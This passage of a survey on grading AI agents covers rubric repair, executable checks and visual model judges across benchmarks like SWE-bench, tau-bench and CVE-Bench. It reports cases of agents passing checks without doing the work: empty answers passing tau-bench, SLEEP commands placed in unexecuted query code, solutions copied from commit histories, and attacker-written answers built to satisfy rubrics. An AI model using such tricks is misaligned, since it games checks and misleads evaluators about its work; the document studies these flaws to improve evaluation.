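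One of those tasks involved a model of a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The agent had to fix, among other things, "hardcoded values that should be formulas". It replaced a typed interest rate of 0.053 with a link to the debt schedule, where 0.018 and 0.035 add up to the same figure. The comparator counted the link as an error because the reference workbook still had the typed number. The agent got full marks under the RubricCraft rubric, which had a criterion that accepted equivalent links. Hasanbeig and colleagues traced only this cell in detail. The comparator had found 46 changed cells in that workbook, so the link alone did not decide the verdict.

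A pass-or-fail checker also separates models poorly. It gave all three models the same result on 225 of the 259 tasks, while each rubric separated the best and worst models by at least 12.5 percentage points on about 44% of the tasks. A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a better rubric. The prompt-only rubric produced the larger gap between the models' average scores, but nearly all of it came from debugging tasks, where it scored GPT-6 Astra far above the others.

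### The same rubric with better evidence

The agents had saved their workbooks without computed values, the problem that the MKA grading prompt warns about. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore had Excel recalculate every formula before grading. To measure the effect of recalculation, they graded 242 of GPT-6 Astra's workbooks three times with it and three times without.

With the RubricCraft rubrics, the verdict changed between gradings for 16.5% of the workbooks when the original files were used and 9.1% when the recalculated files were used. The share of wrong workbooks that passed also fell, from between 43% and 52% to about 32%. Recalculation did not make the prompt-only rubric's verdicts noticeably steadier.

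In two tasks, rereading the criteria would not have revealed the grading problem. In the first, an agent's bond model treated the whole final payment of $15,900 as interest, so it reported a gain of $15,825 instead of the reference's $825. The judge read the formulas in the original file, accepted them and gave the workbook full marks. Given the recalculated figures and the same rubric, the same judge gave it 2.7 out of 4 and identified the errors. In the second task, one of three gradings mistook a figure left over from the starting workbook for the agent's answer and marked a correct model down to 1.6.

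### Did the repairs help?

The headline comparison, 29.5% against 42.6%, is weak evidence for the repair loop because RubricCraft's unrepaired first drafts did about as well as the finished rubrics. The first drafts passed 32.7% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong workbooks, and the repaired rubrics passed 32.1%. The repairs in this run relied on a single attempt per task, and the theory predicts that defects stay hidden in that situation.

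The advantage came from how the first draft was written. RubricCraft's generator had a carefully designed prompt and access to every difference between the starting workbook and the reference workbook. The writer of the prompt-only rubric had neither. A rubric writer who has seen the answer writes a better rubric, but we can conclude little from this about tasks without a reference solution.

Hasanbeig and colleagues ran a second version of the loop that used the attempts of all three models. It revised 29 rubrics, including 20 that a single attempt had not flagged. They had agents audit 19 of these 20 repairs by checking them against the cells where the models and the reference disagreed. The agents judged that 11 repairs were improvements, 4 were harmful and 4 made no difference. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

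This is the paper's most interesting result but also its least secure, partly because agents did the auditing and the loop had tuned the rubrics on the same workbooks it then graded. Measured against the reference workbooks, the repairs made grading worse, and the repaired rubrics passed 40.6% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong workbooks. If the references were wrong, some of those passes were correct. Others were not, because a few repairs had accepted a mistake that all three models shared. When models from different companies agree with each other but not with a reference, a person should recheck the reference, but the models' agreement doesn't prove they are right.

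### Looking for bad work that passes

RubricCraft finds gaps in a rubric when ordinary attempts reveal them. RubricArmor, a system by Yang and colleagues, searches for gaps deliberately by having an attacking model write an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion and still fail the user. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

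They distinguish rubrics that omit a criterion, as in the Paris example, from rubrics that include the criterion but word it too loosely. For the sales job, an attacker could put the August warning in a hidden sheet of the workbook. This would literally meet the criterion "The deliverable warns that August is missing for the north", but the manager would never see the warning. Requiring the warning to appear where a reader of the summary will notice it fixes the criterion.

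An attack counts only if the answer passes every criterion and a separate quality judge, which isn't given the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious fault. A repair is accepted only if the bad answer then loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the repair has kept the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

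Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of chatbot answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the request picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them, the figure was 71.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing a concrete bad answer, and little came from asking a model to criticise its own rubric. On one set of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain did not come from longer lists.

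All these tests used chat answers. Nobody in this study tried to build a convincing but faulty workbook, which takes far more effort than writing a faulty paragraph. Models also decided which faults were serious, so a kind of fault that neither the attacker nor the quality judge recognized would go undetected in every round. Yang and colleagues designed the method for use in training models on rubric scores, which strongly rewards a model for finding gaps in the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics*, a benchmark they cite, tests generated rubrics with misleading answers to impossible tasks.

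### Experts and models as authors

Sharma and colleagues did not use a model to write or revise their criteria, because they worried that people who edit a model's draft would be anchored to it and overlook what it left out. One person wrote each question and rubric, a second reviewed them over several rounds, and a third made final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each question's field.

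This is too expensive for most benchmarks of agents' work, so a model writes the first draft of the rubric. The evidence on the quality of these drafts is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, systems that wrote their own criteria chose the better of two answers about 58% of the time, and using the experts' criteria raised that by 27 percentage points. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap. But the researchers had picked pairs that would fool a careless judge, often with a worse answer that was longer or better formatted, and they did not test today's strongest models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a case in which poor generated rubrics made GPT-4o, a much older model, less accurate than it was with no rubric.

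*DoGBench* (2026), which grades agents on writing software documentation, is more encouraging. Its model-written rubrics covered 90.9% of the 242 criteria that the software's maintainers approved. The models had researched each task and followed writing principles that experts had reviewed, which may explain much of the difference. Only 59.8% of the models' criteria appeared in the maintainers' rubrics, but many of the extra ones were routine checks that reviewers tend to leave unsaid. The experts often agreed with the extra criteria when they read them, so an expert's list is not a complete standard either.

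Easy extra criteria can inflate scores. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tested medical answers about pancreatic cancer, found that model-written rubrics gave scores 17.9 points higher on average than rubrics curated by people, with the top model reaching 95.2%. The ranking barely changed, as 18 of 22 models moved by at most one place. A developer could therefore have used either set to compare models, but the choice would have mattered a lot when judging whether a model was good enough.

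In *SkillForgeBench*, a model drafts the grading criteria and experts edit them. The tasks come from "skills", written guides that teach an agent how to do a type of job. An agent attempts each task once with the guide and once without it. A model then compares the two runs and drafts criteria from the differences, some about the finished work and some about how the agent did it. Two experts then split compound criteria, remove trivial formatting checks, and write clear conditions for passing and failing.

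Two experts then audited a sample of 771 criteria about finished work and 840 about process. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were between 4.4 and 4.6. Across the whole audit, which also covered the tasks, 95.9% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. This doesn't show that they agreed on which criteria were weak, because if both gave mostly fours and fives, nearly all their ratings would be within a point anyway. The experts also rated the criteria about finished work for relevance, observability and redundancy, but none of those ratings would reveal a missing criterion.

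The sample rubric in *SkillForgeBench* has some of the faults described above. The task is to analyse how concentrated the world's nickel supply is, and a single criterion requires a country share, several concentration measures, a time series, source labels, a confidence level and warnings. None of the ten criteria about the finished work states what Indonesia's share should be. The instructions for drafting criteria forbid details taken from the agent's own runs, so that the rubric does not favour one solution. This protects unusual but valid work, but it means the grader has to find the right number itself.

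Researchers disagree about when to show attempts to the person or model writing the rubric. Zhang and colleagues kept their experts from seeing any answers, because criteria written around a particular answer may favour it. *DuMateBench* fixes its rubrics before any agent's work is graded, for the same reason. RubricCraft and *SkillForgeBench* use attempts as a guide to what the criteria should be. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by revising the rubric on one set of attempts, freezing it, and scoring a different set.

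They also need somebody who can tell a good repair from a bad one. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes another automatic method for improving rubrics, recommends that human experts always review the result. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six people spent about 150 hours correcting model-written rubrics. For each of 30 tasks, they then made two to four presentations, aiming for a different level of completion in each, and checked whether the rubric's scores matched those levels. Because they had chosen the levels in advance, they could look for the fault in the rubric when the scores did not match.

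## What can an executable check prove, and when is it wrong?

An *executable check* is a program that tests whether files, code or the state of a system meet a condition. It can settle some rubric criteria without a model's judgement. A pass proves only that the condition held when the program ran. How well a pass indicates good work depends on how well the check's author chose the condition, and audits of well-known benchmarks have found many poor choices.

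### Four kinds of check

The table applies the four main kinds to the sales job. It assumes the web page's code has a function that adds up a region's monthly figures.

| Kind of check | Example | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The workbook opens and has a sheet called "Summary" | A program can read the file and find the expected parts | Whether anything in the file is right |
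| Unit test | The function returns 60 for months of 10, 20 and 30 | The code gives the expected result for those inputs | All other inputs, and whether the page uses the function correctly |
| Comparison with a reference file | Every cell matches the expert's workbook | The two files agree wherever the script compares them | Whether the expert was right |
| Query of a database or application state | The 35 original files are unchanged | The system is in the expected state at that moment | What the agent told the user, and anything the query doesn't cover |

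Format checks prove the least, but they can prevent needless failures. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes an automatic grader for notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and charts. Before the deadline, students could check only whether their notebook opened and contained the expected questions. A student who had accidentally deleted a heading could restore it before grading.

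Unit tests are the usual way to grade code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench uses them. Its problems come from open-source Python projects, and each has two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

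Fuzz testing generates inputs automatically and compares the new code's results with those of a trusted version. It catches a bug only if at least one input makes the results differ. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every test input is negative, code that always returns zero will pass.

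A file comparison repeats any mistake in the reference file and can mark harmless differences as errors, as the SpreadsheetBench comparator did in Hasanbeig and colleagues' study.

State queries avoid some of this because they check the result the user wanted, such as a reservation in a database. Zhu and colleagues advise accepting every end state that a successful agent could reach. The check should also cover parts of the system that the agent had no reason to touch.

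But a query is only useful if the simulated system works. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records, that returned an "accepted" message to the agent without writing anything. The grader looked for that message in the transcript and never queried the records.

Even a simple check can go wrong in both directions. This one tests whether the annual total in the sales workbook equals the sum of the records:

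```
expected = sum of the "amount" column across the 35 files
for each cell in the "Summary" sheet:
    if cell value == expected:
        return PASS
return FAIL
```

Suppose the north's August figure is missing, and an agent invents one and counts it in the cell labelled "Annual total". A note further down gives the total without the invented figure. The script finds the expected number in the note and passes the workbook, although the "Annual total" cell is wrong.

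Suppose another agent's total is correct, but Excel added the amounts in a different order from the script. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so changing the order can change the sum slightly, many places after the decimal point. If the two sums differ at all, the script fails the workbook because it requires an exact match.

The check could allow a difference of half a cent and read only the cell beside the words "Annual total". That would fix both errors, but the check would then reject a workbook that says "Total for the year". Zhu and colleagues recommend that the task state any format the check relies on, so that an agent that ignores the format has failed to follow an instruction. Stating the format makes the request a little less like one a manager would write.

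### Tests that reject correct code

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, was supposed to solve this problem for code. Companies used it widely to report their models' progress.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the selected tasks were faulty too. At least six software engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the tests investigated each one, and then a researcher made the final decision.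 In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task.

The counts below come from the published percentages, so some are approximate.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Main fault: tests can accept incomplete work | no separate count | 30 | 69 |
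| Main fault: usually one that rejects valid work | at least 75 | about 170 | about 180 |

Of the 75 tasks in the first column, 49 had tests that required a particular implementation. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail with an import error.

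The other 26 had tests for things that weren't in the task description. In one, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

The February audit found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, but it examined only tasks that a strong model often failed. Those 82 faulty tasks would still be 16% of the 500-task benchmark even if the other 362 were perfect. Because the audit started from failures, it was also a poor way to find tests so lenient that they accept incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect fix.

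When tests are too strict, a pass can also reflect memory of the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests depended on a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

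Models must also have passed some faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, because the best reported pass rate was 80.3% and even the lower count of faulty tasks leaves only 73% of the benchmark intact. The tests may have been lenient, or a solution may have happened to match the expected names. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

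OpenAI's figures suggest that false fails are the main problem, but *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, reports that tests were most often too lenient. The audit covered 100 randomly chosen tasks and was done with help from Claude. One task asked for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests still supplied an email address. Another task's tests required the wrong answer from an "is not one of" operator, so a correct solution would fail.

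The two audits chose their tasks differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that its filter had flagged, and a test that accepts everything produces no puzzling failures to investigate. The engineers also found more than twice as many lenient tests as the agents did. For both reasons, OpenAI's count of lenient tests is probably too low.

### Empty answers and changing websites

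Checks on other kinds of agent work have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues found that in seven of the ten agent benchmarks they assessed, a passing result did not reliably show that the agent had completed the task.

A well-known example is tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the check passes if the database is unchanged. But an agent that returns empty answers also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o.

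The checks for a few other tasks searched the agent's reply for text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database passed those as well, for a total of 40%.

KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, used fuzz testing but varied only the numbers in the inputs, not the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory. Code that would break on other shapes could pass, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

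The researchers found a loose state check in their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack vulnerable web applications. One kind of attack makes the database pause when a guess is correct, so the attacker can work out the database's contents from the delays. The check searched the database log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that agents could pass by placing the command in a part of the query that never ran. The new check requires agents to extract specific data. Success rates on the affected tasks fell by up to 32.5%.

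OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, had the opposite problem. Its Chrome tasks relied on live websites, and later changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a website that dropped the label `search-date` from its code. The script still looked for that label, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such changes lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. A check that once worked may therefore need testing again, even if nobody has edited it.

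Developers have since repaired many of these faults. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository for Zhu and colleagues' study, includes patches for the empty-answer problem and the 13 OSWorld tasks. *SABER* (2025) found further problems in tau-bench, including contradictory booking policies and a customer who wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several on file. It also provides a corrected version of the benchmark.

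Sierra, the company that makes tau-bench, used outside audits to fix the benchmark. Its *𝜏³-Bench* corrects wrong expected actions and tightens the grading criteria, and Sierra has made more than 75 task fixes, according to its *τ-Bench* repository. But the original tasks are still available. A Princeton leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the old airline set lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks.

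*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treats such repairs as routine maintenance. Its agents audited Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and proposed changes for the maintainers to review; those they accepted became version 2.1. Among other things, the audit requires a known correct solution to run reliably within the task's limits, because a correct program should not fail when the machine runs short of memory.

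Grading software needs as much care as the tasks do. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) cites a case in which a score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, with no error message, when saved tau2-bench runs were regraded.

A model can also write the checks, which matters because many real tasks come without any. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents a task and its starting environment, but no solution, and asked them to write a program to grade later attempts. Their best system agreed well with the official verdicts on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench (kappa 0.79), but less well on Terminal-Bench (kappa 0.47). The checks that standard coding agents managed to deliver erred mainly by failing correct attempts.

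### Scripts and judges on the same conversations

Despite these faults, a script may still grade better than a model judge. In Im's study of tau2-bench, the judge was consistent but often disagreed with the benchmark's script, nearly always by being more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the script failed, and failed only 17 that the script passed.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Im also tested a minimal rule that needs no model:

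```
PASS if (task calls for a database change) == (a change occurred)
```

The table shows how well each grader matched the human labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly. The figures are estimates for the full set of conversations.

| Grader | Agreement | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's script | 82% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | 58% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
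| Minimal rule | 77% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The minimal rule caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled conversations. The judge passed all 11 when it read shortened transcripts and 10 when it read the full ones.

The rule's perfect record is partly due to Im's definition of a forbidden change as any change the task didn't call for, because the rule marks every such case as a failure. The rule also uses information the judge doesn't have about whether the task calls for a change. A company would have to specify this for each type of request before using the rule with real customers.

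A harder test is the full set of 53 conversations in which the humans thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The minimal rule caught 24 of these, and the benchmark's script caught 40. In most of the cases the rule missed, a change was needed and the agent made one, but its content or timing was wrong. For example, the rule would pass an agent that booked the wrong flight. The GPT-4.1 mini judge still caught fewer than the rule did, between 6 and 9 of the 53 depending on the setup.

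GPT-4.1 mini is a small, old model. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, agreeing with the humans about as often as the minimal rule did, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im also gave it the company's policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans considered entirely correct. The benchmark's script failed 9 of those 55, but no judge in the study matched its overall accuracy on this question.

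Neither approach was a reliable way to tell whether an agent had followed the policy. The four main graders, including a version of the judge that was given the policy, agreed with the human labels 60% to 67% of the time. Labeling every conversation compliant would have matched them 69% of the time. The two people also often disagreed about compliance, so it's unclear how much of the problem lies with the graders.

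### Should the script decide?

SWE-bench uses test results as the score. In sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues give test results to a judge as evidence. In a third arrangement, work that fails a scripted check cannot pass, but passing the check is not always enough.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) propose giving scripts a veto over model judges. They compared official verdicts with experts' verdicts on 496 tasks from four benchmarks of tool use and found 92 disagreements, or 18.5%. Both scripts and model judges had made mistakes. In the researchers' own benchmark, scripts first test required facts, such as whether a calendar event exists. A judge then assesses qualities such as the clarity of the agent's reply, but it can't overturn a failed check. They report 95.5% agreement with experts.

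The veto stops a polite, fluent agent from getting credit for something it never did, but it also makes a script's false fails final. If the sales script rejects a correct total over a tiny rounding difference, no judge can overturn the failure. A judge that received the result as evidence could see that the two numbers matched to the cent. It could also see that a coding test had failed only because the agent chose a different function name.

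That freedom is useful only if the judge reads the evidence well, and Im's results give some reason to doubt that it does. They aren't conclusive, because Im's judge never saw the script's verdict or the final database. None of these studies compares the policies on the same work.

The judge also has to receive all the relevant evidence. Im tested a model that reviewed agents' database changes before they took effect. In one conversation, it rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The records included the order's status, but the software cut each message to 800 characters and the status began at character 950.

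Whether a script should decide seems to depend on the criterion. It should when the request allows only one answer and a program can read that answer directly, as with a total, a reservation, or a file the agent had to leave alone. If the database contradicts the agent's message, the script should rely on the database, as Zhang and colleagues require of the checks their Veritas system writes.

When a task allows many designs, test results work better as evidence for a judge than as the final grade, because the judge can consider why a test failed. If a feature worked before the agent's change and fails afterwards, something is probably broken. But if a test fails because it can't find a function with a particular name, the agent may simply have chosen a different name from the original programmer. A passing result isn't fully reliable either, particularly if nobody has tried the tests on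 deliberately incomplete work.

Scripts can do little to check some criteria. In Heiner and colleagues' benchmark, 203 of the 374 criteria that can cause an attempt to fail are about something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent questioned a bad assumption or reported its checks honestly. A script can supply facts for some of these, but a person or a model still has to read what the agent wrote.

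One task may need both a script and a judge. When an airline customer asks for something forbidden, a script can confirm that the database is unchanged, and a judge can decide whether the agent explained the refusal to the customer. An empty answer would pass the first criterion and fail the second. In the sales job, a script can list the months missing from the folder, and a judge can decide whether the manager would understand the agent's warning about them.

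## Can a model judge how a web page, slide or chart looks?

To decide whether the sales chart is legible, an automatic grader needs an image of the page and a model that can judge it. So far, models do this fairly well when told exactly what to look for. They are much less reliable when scoring a layout or searching a page for any kind of problem.

### From a file to an image

A program captures a web page by loading it in a browser with no visible window and saving an image of what the window would show. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent benchmark of 1,825 requests for web pages, games and other visual programs, uses a window of 1024 by 768 pixels. It takes one screenshot before, one during and one after a scripted interaction. A model judge receives all three, along with the request, the agent's code and a ten-item checklist.

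The judge receives only what fits in the window. On the sales page, a window that small might show the heading and the chart but not a table of monthly figures further down, and it would leave out anything that ran off the right-hand edge. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) calls a judge that uses fixed-size screenshots "structurally blind" to layout defects. A better prompt can't help, because the capture software crops the overflowing content before the judge receives the image.

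A screenshot of the opening page would miss anything that appears later, such as a month's exact figure if the sales chart shows it only when the pointer rests on that month's bar. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses video instead. In this benchmark, models rebuild a web page from a recording of it. Software then records the rebuilt page at 2560 by 1440 pixels while scrolling and hovering over the parts that respond to the pointer. Video can still miss a quick animation, since most models in the study received only two frames per second.

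*WebRISE* (2026), which tests whether generated pages work, combines screenshots with a record of the page's structure. An agent operates the page, and the software takes a screenshot before and after each step and logs the changes in between. The log can catch a "saving" message that appears and vanishes between the two screenshots. In one example, a shopper unticks the only item in a basket and the tick disappears, but the total stays the same. A screenshot of the opening page would not have revealed this fault. If the window cuts off something relevant, the judge may use only what is fully visible, and a verdict of "uncertain" does not count as a pass.

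Slides, documents and workbooks first have to be converted into page images, which give the judge a common format. *ReDeck* (2026), a system that turns documents into slides, uses images so that one judge can grade PowerPoint, PDF and web decks. For workbooks, the judge also needs access to the cells, because page images don't show the formulas.

### Pictures, code or both?

*ArtifactsBench* tested how much screenshots help a model judge. Front-end engineers scored six models' responses to 280 requests without seeing the judge's scores. The study then compared pairs of responses to the same request and counted how often the judge and the engineers ranked them in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, agreed with the engineers on 87.1% of pairs when given the code and one screenshot, and on 91.0% when given the code and three screenshots. In a separate test, agreement was 79.1% with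 code alone and 74.9% with images alone.

Another judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.4% without images in one test and 61.8% in the other, so the two tests may not have used the same set-up. This makes the gain from adding the first screenshot uncertain. In the test that included screenshots, Qwen did slightly worse with them than without, so images may not help a judge that reads them poorly.

*ArtifactsBench* also reports 94.4% consistency with WebDev Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The figure measures how closely the two rankings of models agree, not how often the judge was right about individual pages.

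*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results when judges compared 654 pairs of web pages, choosing the better page or declaring a tie. GPT-4.1, the best judge, agreed with the experts' labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. Its agreement was 69.6% with the code alone but only about 61% with screenshots alone, so nearly all the useful information was in the code.

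That may be because the judges received only a screenshot of each page as it first loaded. About a third of the requests were for games and apps, and an opening screen shows little of how a game plays. The code at least describes what should happen after a click.

Dai and colleagues found that a video of the page in use was slightly more informative to judges than the code. Five designers compared 50 pairs of rebuilt pages and chose the page in each pair that was closer to the original. The table shows how often, on average, three model judges agreed with the designers.

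| Evidence given to the judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

A judge that read only the code could give high marks to a page that came out blank. Judges that saw only the video had trouble separating the better models. Using the code and video together worked well, but only when the judge also had a rubric.

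### Telling the judge what to look for

Each criterion in the *WebVR* rubrics is a yes-or-no check of one visible property, such as whether a heading is centred or a button changes colour when the pointer is over it. Each page has between 32 and 248 criteria. Without a rubric, the judges gave inflated scores that hardly separated good models from bad ones.

This study's often-quoted 96% agreement comes from a single judge, Kimi-K2.5, and amounts to 48 of 50 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The task also suits a detailed rubric because there is an original page to match. The sales chart has no original, so a rubric with a hundred checks on its appearance would unfairly penalize good charts with a different design.

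Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit from yes-or-no criteria when judges graded each page separately. GPT-4.1's scores agreed with the experts' preferences 60.9% of the time with five-point scales and 65.0% with yes-or-no criteria. For DeepSeek-V3, agreement rose from 59.9% to 66.3%. Criteria made little difference when a judge saw both pages at once, because the judge only had to decide which was better and didn't need a consistent standard for what separates a three from a four.

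People also agree more often when they have a rubric. In a pilot with 100 pairs of pages, two experts agreed 65% of the time without a rubric. On 50 pairs with a rubric, they agreed 92% of the time. Much of the disagreement without a rubric was about when to call a tie, since the experts agreed 91% of the time when ties were left out.

Criteria don't help much if the judge can't tell whether a feature works. Li and colleagues built 502 tests of single functions to measure this. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, recognised 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed did not work. An agent that clicked through the page recognised only 70% of the working features, partly because it failed to operate some pages correctly, and 18% of the features it passed did not work. Each was right 75.1% of the time overall.

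Judges could also be too literal. One criterion required a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". Both the model and the clicking agent rejected the label, although the instructions allowed equivalent wording.

### Scoring a layout

The strongest evidence that software can grade appearance comes from *WebRISE*. On 300 generated pages, its visual evaluator agreed with the majority of human annotators with a kappa of 0.69, close to the 0.77 between two people. The comparison slightly favours the software, because a majority verdict is usually steadier than one person's.

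The evaluator measures alignment and the contrast between text and background, and compares the page with the supplied design if there is one. A model then looks at a picture of the page and scores qualities such as white space and polish. The kappa therefore describes the whole evaluator, not the model alone. It applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, which are coarser than scores.

How a page looked was a poor guide to whether it worked. The pages one model built from structured text outlines scored 80.8 out of 100 for appearance, but only 15.5% of the required interactions worked.

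*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well a model judges visuals depends heavily on what it is asked about them. Models wrote illustrated explanations of school problems, and 20 people rated 30 of the explanations. The researchers compared these ratings with Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the work in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for agreement by chance.

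| Question about the diagrams | Judge and people (correlation) | People with each other (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the diagram represent the problem? | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Do the text and diagrams fit together? | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Do the diagrams share one style? | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Is the layout clear? | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The judge often missed overlapping elements and misaligned labels, the kind of fault that could ruin the sales chart. Bi and colleagues report that people noticed these faults readily but disagreed about the layout scores. They may have disagreed because the layout score combined overlaps, spacing and the drawing conventions of each subject, so two people could see the same overlap and disagree about how much it mattered. Such disagreement limits how closely a judge's scores can match people's.

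More specific questions seem to help. The judge in *ReDeck*, GPT-5.4, looks at one slide at a time and lists any faults of four defined types, including clipped text, clipped images and overlapping elements. The team compared its verdicts with labels on 150 slides from people who did not write the paper. For those three faults, the reported measures ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, and clipped text scored higher than overlaps on every measure. The set-up differs from *EduIllustrate*'s in too many ways to attribute the result to the narrower question alone, but it shows that current models can detect some overlaps.

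False alarms are a bigger worry when the judge has to find faults without being told where to look. When *ScreenProof* (2026) tested this in November, leading models reported faults in 18% to 62% of real screenshots labelled clean and 18% to 82% of clean generated pages. Some of those reports may have been correct. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, including pages labelled clean that had a fault. Even so, a grader that flags half of all good pages would be useless for deciding whether the sales page passes.

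The judges also missed real faults. On one page with a row of cards, the air quality card had lost the background that the others kept, and no judge in the test detected the fault.

Models are also better at noticing that a design has a flaw than at locating it. In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), the best model scored 0.609 on questions about flaws, where it could answer that a design had none. No model reached 0.20 when asked to mark where the flaw was.

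### Judging content from a picture

The worst result comes from *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which takes its tasks from real office requests at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded web pages, slides, PDFs and spreadsheets from images, and other work from its text. People then scored 24 deliverables of each kind. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.790 for text deliverables and −0.259 for visual ones, so the judge tended to give slightly lower scores to visual work that people rated more highly.

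With only 24 items, the true correlation for visual work could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. The judge may simply have been no better than random, but it is very unlikely to have been as good as it was on text.

The result is also only partly about looks, because Zhong and colleagues asked the judge to score accuracy, relevance, depth and usefulness as well as communication. In one task, the agent had to reconcile two versions of a company's revenue figures, one of which had errors in many cells. An image of the finished workbook can show that it is tidy, but not whether the agent compared the two versions correctly. The low correlation is therefore a reason not to grade a workbook's content from pictures, but it is little evidence about whether a model can spot an unreadable chart.

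Adding a second model as a judge would not have exposed the problem, because two models can miss the same flaws. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet ranked 1,428 pieces of visual work similarly, with a correlation of 0.866. But agreement was easier to reach on this set because the work came from 32 combinations of models and agent software, some much weaker than others.

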